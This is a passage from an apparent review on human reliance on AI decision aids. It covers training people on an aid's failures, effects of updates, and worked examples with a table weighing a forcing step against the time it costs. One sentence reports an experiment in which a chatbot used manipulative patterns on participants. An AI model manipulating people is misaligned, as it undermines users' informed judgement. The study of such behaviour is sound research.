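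Every clinician took the tutorial, so the study can't show how much of their skill came from it. Their sense of when to search lasted through several hours of work, but Levy and colleagues did not test whether it lasted for weeks.

People's knowledge of an aid is also tied to the version they learned it on, as the incompatible update in Bansal and colleagues' game showed. Removing the labels had much the same effect, because the computer failed where the clinicians had good reason to trust it. An organisation that trains its staff on an aid's weaknesses therefore has to retrain them whenever an update changes those weaknesses.

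Showing people failures can also put them off a good aid. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* notes that people who have seen an AI adviser make a mistake may prefer a human one, even if the AI is usually better. Training should therefore show successes and failures in realistic proportions. The review also describes an intervention in which people learned by observing others. It reduced their biases and made them take more advice, so training can reduce underreliance too.

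Warnings given in advance may not change what people do. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, two groups learned about manipulative patterns before talking to the chatbot. They reported more suspect messages than the other participants. They also followed the chatbot's recommendations less often, but this decrease was not significant (p = 0.073). Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which steps taken during diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias. Such teaching covers errors in general, so we can infer little from it about the effect of learning where a particular aid fails.

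An instructor had told the pilot of Asiana flight 214 about the autothrottle exception, and some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study failed to use knowledge they had. Both cases suggest that people need to practise dealing with a failure as well as hear about it, but neither tested this by comparing pilots who had practised with pilots who had not.

Levy and colleagues propose planting occasional wrong suggestions during normal work and telling people when they have accepted one. People would get feedback on their own errors, and this could continue after an update. But the planted errors could mislead people about when the aid fails if they did not resemble the real ones. Someone would also have to make sure that no planted error stayed in a patient's record.

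### When a forcing step is worth the time

Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an aid and, without a forcing step, follows every recommendation. The forcing step makes them answer before they see the recommendation, which adds 30 seconds to each case. When the aid then disagrees with them, they keep two-thirds of their right answers but only a quarter of their wrong ones, which shows that they have some sense of when they are right.

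In the first example, the aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and the person, working alone, in 75. The person is equally accurate whether the aid is right or wrong, so they have the right answer in 15 of the aid's 20 wrong cases and the wrong answer in 20 of its 80 right cases. They keep 10 of those right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, so the step gains 10 correct decisions and loses 5.

In the second example, the aid is right in 90 cases and the person in 60. The person could now correct only 6 of the aid's errors and corrects 4, but rejects good advice in 9 of the 36 cases where that could happen.

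| Example | Correct without the step | Bad advice rejected | Good advice rejected | Correct with the step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid 80% right, person 75% | 80 | 10 | 5 | 85 | 50 minutes |
| Aid 90% right, person 60% | 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 | 50 minutes |
| Aid 90% right, person 60%, step used only on 20 doubtful cases | 90 | 4 | 1 | 93 | 10 minutes |

Overreliance falls from 100 percent to 50 percent in the first example and to 60 percent in the second, so a researcher who measured only overreliance would count both as successes. In the first, each extra correct decision takes 10 minutes, which is a short time for a cancer diagnosis but a long time for choosing a meal. In the second, the added step takes time and also makes decisions worse, because it prevents 4 cases of accepting bad advice but causes 9 of rejecting good advice. It could still be justified if accepting bad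 advice did more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

The result also depends on how well people can tell when their own answer is right. In the first example, if they kept half of their first answers, whether right or wrong, the step would gain 7.5 correct decisions and lose 10. Errors that people and the AI share would also reduce the benefit.

In the last row of the table, the aid marks 20 cases as doubtful, and these contain all 10 of its errors. Using the step only on those cases corrects as many errors as using it on every case, and loses far fewer good recommendations. Buçinca et al. and Ashktorab et al. both recommend this kind of selective forcing. It also interrupts people less often, which may matter. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts.

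Few aids could identify their doubtful cases this well. If 5 of the 10 errors fell outside the marked cases, the person would see those 5 without a forcing step, and might take its absence as a sign that the advice was safe.
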